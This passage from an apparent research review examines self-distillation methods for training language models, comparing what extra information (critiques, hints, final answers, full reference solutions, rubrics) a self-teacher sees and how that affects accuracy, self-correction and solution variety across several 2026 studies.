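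The choice of checkpoints adds to the uncertainty. For each method and measure, Kara and Ersoy took the best of seven checkpoint scores on the test problems. As a result, the critique's three scores come from two different versions of the model, and all the figures are probably a little too high. Kara and Ersoy acknowledge that a fair comparison needs separate validation problems. They report a final gap in average accuracy between the distillation methods and GRPO of about 8 points, well below the 11 and 16 points at the best checkpoints. If the 8 points apply to both methods, the critique's lead over the reference solution had mostly disappeared by the end of training.

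*One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) reviews research on self-distillation up to August 2026 and gives further reasons for caution. On a 30-question test, scores can differ by up to 15 points between random seeds when each question is answered only once, though using twelve answers per question reduces this problem. The review also cites evidence that even a random training signal can raise the scores of Qwen models, but not those of Llama or OLMo models. Kara and Ersoy used one Qwen model and had no condition with irrelevant critiques.

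The explanation based on advantages seems more secure than the 5-point lead. A self-teacher that has read a differently worded solution will predict different words, and this should hold for other models and larger tests. How much this lowers accuracy is much less certain.

### Hints, answers and no extra information

In *DOPD*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested hints that fall short of a correction. Their main experiments use strong-to-weak distillation, in which a larger model teaches a smaller one. Here Qwen3-8B taught Qwen3-1.7B, with long reasoning turned off in both. GPT-5.4 wrote hints that divided each problem into steps without carrying them out or giving the answer. A hint for the $80 problem might be to find the price after the cut and then apply the rise to that price. Such a hint is directive but leaves all the arithmetic to the model.

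According to Robert and Qader, the experiment compared five conditions: the final answer, step-by-step hints with the working, step-by-step hints without the working, a summary of the hints, and no extra information. They report three of the scores on C-Eval, a collection of Chinese exam questions. The table also includes the untrained student and ordinary distillation, taken from Yu and colleagues' main results.

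| Training | C-Eval score |
|---|---|
| none | 60.4 |
| ordinary distillation, no extra information | 65.2 |
| DOPD, final answer | 59.5 |
| DOPD, no extra information | 63.0 |
| DOPD, hints without the working | 71.3 |

Providing the final answer worked worse than providing no information, and left the student slightly below its untrained score. Hints without the working did far better. This is the best evidence so far that a partial correction can teach more than the answer. But the scores come from one test, and the student learned from a larger model, which can pass on skills that a self-teacher lacks.

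The hints also worked only with the right training method. When Yu and colleagues added hints to ordinary distillation and showed them only to the teacher, the student improved a little faster at first and then got worse. When they showed the hints to both models, the student gained less than without them. They call the underlying problem "privilege illusion". The teacher looks better than the student partly because it is more capable and partly because it has read the hint, but the student can learn only from the difference in capability.

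DOPD tries to separate the two by giving both models the hint while they score each token. The gap between them is

*A* = |log *p*_teacher(token | *x*, hint, answer so far) − log *p*_student(token | *x*, hint, answer so far)|.

Both models have the hint, so a large gap between them can't come from it and probably reflects a difference in skill. The student learns from the teacher at full strength on tokens where the gap is large and the teacher gives the higher probability. Training is weaker on the other tokens, and for some of them the target is the student with the hint instead of the teacher.

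To check whether the gap was meaningful, Yu and colleagues left out a fifth of the tokens during ordinary distillation. Leaving out the tokens with the largest gaps removed about half of the improvement after 100 training steps. Leaving out random tokens, or those with the smallest gaps, made little difference.

Across eight tests, DOPD raised the student's average score from 39.1 to 51.4, close to the teacher's 52.8, while ordinary distillation raised it to 43.9. The method as a whole works well, but the gain can't be credited to the hints alone.

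### Losses in reasoning models

A reference solution can also do harm. Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, trained five reasoning models on about 15,000 problems, using a self-teacher that saw the reference solution, as in Kara and Ersoy's comparison. They tested the models on 90 problems from three mathematics competitions, with 16 answers per problem and a limit of almost 39,000 tokens per answer.

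| Reasoning model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.2% | 30.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1% | 53.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.5% | 57.8% |
| Qwen3-4B-Think-2507 | 72.0% | 68.3% |
| OLMo-7B-Think | 61.2% | 60.4% |

All five models got worse. OLMo's drop in accuracy was small enough to be due to chance, but the smallest Qwen model lost about a sixth of its accuracy. When Kaur and colleagues repeated the training with three random seeds, accuracy fell in every run.

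The loss came from the reference solution, not from distillation itself. Distilling Qwen3-8B into Qwen3-1.7B without extra information raised the smaller model's average from 37.2% to 39.2%, but when the teacher also had the reference solution, the average fell to 35.0%. Both runs limited training answers to 4,096 tokens, so that limit can't explain the difference.

Whether the student used long reasoning during training also mattered. In a larger training run, Qwen3-4B fell from 59.1% to 53.2% when it trained with long reasoning on, but scored 59.0% when reasoning was off in training and on in the test. Kara and Ersoy also turned the student's reasoning off for training, so they may have avoided the worst of this drop.

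The trained models lost accuracy mainly when the token limit was high. With a limit of 4,096 or 8,192 tokens, they did as well as the original models or better. At 32,000 or more, the originals caught up or overtook them, because the trained models gave shorter answers and gained less from the extra tokens. A developer who tested only at the lower limits would have concluded that the training worked.

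The self-teacher did not have this problem. With the solution in its prompt, it wrote much shorter answers and was still likely to solve a problem in at least one attempt. The student learned to write shorter answers too, but it did not have the solution to rely on.

### Why the model stops checking itself

In the reasoning models, self-correction was heavily penalised. Kaur and colleagues had two versions of a larger teacher, one with the reference solution and one without, score the same answers by Qwen3-1.7B. In one wrong answer, the model wrote "But wait", and the teacher with the solution gave these two tokens advantages of about −2 and −5. It also penalised "but" and "Maybe" in a correct answer. The teacher without the solution tended to favour such tokens.

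A teacher model that has the solution has no reason to reconsider, so it assigns a low probability to words like "wait". Learning from this teacher makes the student less likely to reconsider, which can make it worse at correcting itself, since it doesn't have the solution and may need to rethink its answer. Qwen3-1.7B wrote "wait" 3.9 times per 1,000 tokens before training and 2.5 times after learning from a larger teacher with the solution. The rate barely changed when the same teacher didn't have the solution.

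Kaur and colleagues think the problem affects more than a few words. They count a position in an answer as a "fork" if the most likely next token has a probability below 25%, since the reasoning could then continue in several ways. In reasoning by Qwen3-4B, the median share of positions that were forks fell from about 8.3% to 3.5% when the model scored its answers with the full solution in its prompt. In a version of the model without long reasoning, the share stayed near 6%. They warn that these measurements don't prove that the drop in forks caused the loss of accuracy.

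Kim and colleagues (2026), whose work Kaur and colleagues discuss, similarly found that when the self-teacher had more information, the student's reasoning became shorter and expressed less uncertainty. This could help on a narrow set of problems like those in training, but it hurt performance on unfamiliar mathematics.

Results for the reasoning models also depended on how much information the self-teacher was given. When it was given only the final answer, the student gained less under short limits but stayed closer to its original accuracy under long ones. The full solution produced the largest early gains and the largest losses. The final answer was therefore the safer choice here, mostly because it changed the model less.

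*Disentangling Self-Distillation* (2026) also found that students learned less when the self-teacher saw only the final answer. In one task, the answers are in base 9. When the self-teacher saw the full solution, the student wrote 7% of its calculations in base 9 if the self-teacher was frozen, and 89% if the self-teacher gradually took on the student's changes. When the self-teacher saw only the answer, the share stayed below 4%. Only the full solution showed the self-teacher a way of working that it could pass on to the student.

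Keeping the model's own reasoning in the self-teacher's prompt may limit the harm. In *On Repulsive and Attractive Teachers* (2026), this let the student's reasoning grow longer during training and gave the highest accuracy. Without it, the student's thinking shrank towards nothing, and replacing the model's answer with an expert's solution strengthened this effect. The step-aligned critique also kept the model's own text.

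### Right more often, in fewer ways

Self-distillation can raise a model's average accuracy while reducing its ability to find unusual solutions. Robert and Qader report that Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B this way and saw pass@1 rise from 71.9% to 73.4%, while pass@16 fell from 83.6% to 78.5%. The model became slightly more reliable on problems it could already solve, but stopped solving some that it had solved only occasionally.

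The self-teacher in that study received a correct answer drawn at random from the model's own attempts. Suppose nine in ten of a model's correct answers to the $80 problem work out the two changes in dollars, and one in ten multiplies by 0.75 and 1.25. The self-teacher will usually receive the dollar method, and its advantages will favour that method. Training will then make the multiplication method even rarer, which leaves the model worse off if a later problem is easier to solve by multiplying. All the examples are correct, so filtering out wrong answers wouldn't prevent this.

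A common way to check for lost variety is to measure entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. That check would not have revealed the loss here, because the self-distilled model had higher entropy than one trained with GRPO even though it produced fewer distinct solutions. It may have worded its solutions in more varied ways while using a narrower range of methods.

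Rubric-conditioned self-distillation aims to preserve different solution methods. The self-teacher receives criteria for a good answer but no solution. For the $80 problem, one criterion might be that each percentage must apply to the price at that point, which either method can satisfy. Robert and Qader report that this preserved variety but raised accuracy only slightly. Human-written rubrics worked far better than model-written ones, so the method may be expensive to use on many problems. A rubric can also contain part of the repair, as the RefineBench checklists did, so the method's success wouldn't show that purely non-directive feedback is enough.

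### What the model could reconstruct for itself

To explain these results, Robert and Qader propose a general rule that extra information helps only if the student could reconstruct it at test time, and does harm if the student has to assume or memorise it.

The idea comes from robotics. In one experiment, a driving program first learned with access to the exact layout of the scene. A second program, which had only a camera, then learned by imitating the first. This worked because the camera image contained the information the first program had used. In other experiments, the teacher acted on information that the learner could not get, and the learner behaved poorly as a result.

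A simple case shows how those habits arise. Suppose a teacher knows which of two closed doors leads outside and walks straight through it. A learner that can't tell the doors apart should look through one before choosing. But the teacher never looks, so a learner that imitates it can do no better than pick a door at random. Writing "wait" in an answer is, for a reasoning model, a bit like looking through a door before choosing.

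Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *DemoPSD*, describe the problem mathematically. Let *x* be the question, *y** the extra information and *y*ₜ the next token. The student can't fully match the self-teacher as long as

I(*y*ₜ; *y** | *x*, answer so far) > 0.

The left side is the mutual information, which measures how much *y** helps to predict the next token given the question and the answer so far. In the doors example it is 1 bit, because the teacher's knowledge settles a choice between two equally likely options. Training can't remove this gap, so after some early progress the student may start to learn shortcuts that depend on information it doesn't have.

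If the gap were zero, however, the extra information would have no effect and the student would learn nothing from the self-teacher. The useful and harmful signals both come from the difference between the self-teacher and the student, so a training method has to separate them.

Li and colleagues do this by trusting the self-teacher less where the two disagree more. Their target for each token is proportional to

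*p*_teacher^(1 − *α*) × *p*_student^*α*,

where *α* grows with the disagreement. Take the second line of the $80 problem, where the student gave "15" a probability of 0.20 and the self-teacher, after feedback, gave it 0.90. With an *α* of 0.5, the target for "15" is only about 0.61.

In this example, the method weakens the correction that the student needs. Kara and Ersoy treat a sharp disagreement as the point where the reasoning went wrong, while Li and colleagues treat it as a warning that the self-teacher is relying on what it has been shown. Both can be right because the disagreement depends on the feedback. When a critique copies the correct steps, disagreement is mostly limited to the error, whereas a full solution in different words creates disagreement in many places, so more of it is likely to be unhelpful. Li and colleagues' method did better than both SDPO and GRPO on four science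 subjects, which suggests that it prevented more harm than it caused there.

AR-OPD starts from what the self-teacher predicts after seeing only the first half of a solution, then adds 60% of the difference that seeing the rest makes. Robert and Qader report that this reduced the number of shortcuts by more than 20%. Under the rule, the first half of a solution gives the student a target it is more likely to reach without help.

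### Cases that do not fit the rule

Yu and colleagues provide the strongest support for the rule, with hints that described steps a student could plausibly produce by itself. Their result for the final answer also fits the rule, but several other results fit it badly.

The step-aligned critique is the hardest case for the rule to explain. Robert and Qader class it as something the model could reconstruct, yet it contains the corrected step, the rest of the solution and the final answer, none of which the model had found. It reveals about as much as the reference solution, which they class as impossible to reconstruct. If access to the solution were the whole problem, the two texts should have worked about equally well. They didn't, and the difference in their wording explains this better than the rule does.

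Robert and Qader also rank the final answer as the riskiest thing to show, ahead of a complete solution, though they acknowledge that the literature only partly supports this ranking. In Kaur and colleagues' experiments, reasoning models suffered more from the complete solution. Robert and Qader also classify a program's test results as reconstructible, although a model that can't run the tests can't know what they would print.

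A comparison on images adds another exception. In *Hint-Informed Self-Distillation for Reasoning Segmentation*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to find the object that a question refers to, such as the appliance that keeps food from spoiling. The self-teacher received either no extra information, the object's true position, or a hint describing the object, its visible features, similar objects nearby and how to locate it. The score is the average overlap between the predicted and true areas, and the last column covers five sets of test images.

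| What the self-teacher saw | Test set with the hardest questions | Average of five sets |
|---|---|---|
| nothing extra | 57.45 | 69.60 |
| the true position | 59.69 | 70.34 |
| the hint | 60.45 | 71.68 |

The hint did best, as the rule predicts. But giving the position alone, which in this task is the final answer, achieved about three quarters of the hint's gain on the hardest questions and over a third of it on average. However, it slightly lowered another measure of overlap on two of the easier sets.

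The training method probably limited any harm. The reward still determined whether an answer was reinforced, and the self-teacher could change the strength of that reinforcement by at most 5%. Its influence faded to nothing after the first quarter of training. It therefore couldn't teach the model to abandon a successful line of reasoning. Whether extra information is harmful may depend as much on how training uses it as on what it contains.

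The rule also needs a clearer definition of "could reconstruct". The answer to a mathematics problem follows from the question, so a good enough solver can always reconstruct it. In the image task, a model with good enough vision can find the object. The phrase must therefore mean that the particular model being trained could reconstruct the information with reasonable effort, which is a matter of degree and changes during training. To test the rule, researchers would have to measure this ability in advance, for example by how often the untrained model produces the hint when asked for one. The rule would then predict that a model learns more from a hint it produces half the time than from one it never produces. Robert and Qader know of no study that has tested their related explanation as a predictor, or that has compared all the main kinds of information in self-distillation using the same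 models and tests.

Such a comparison should include training on an accurate explanation of the error without the correction, which none of these experiments did. Testing this with Kara and Ersoy's method would only require new instructions for the critic to copy the correct steps, explain what is wrong with the next one, and stop. If a model trained this way did as well as one whose critic also wrote the correction, the correction would be unnecessary for learning. It would also be useful to test the reference solution, reworded to follow the model's own steps as far as they are right, to see how much of the critique's advantage came from familiar wording.
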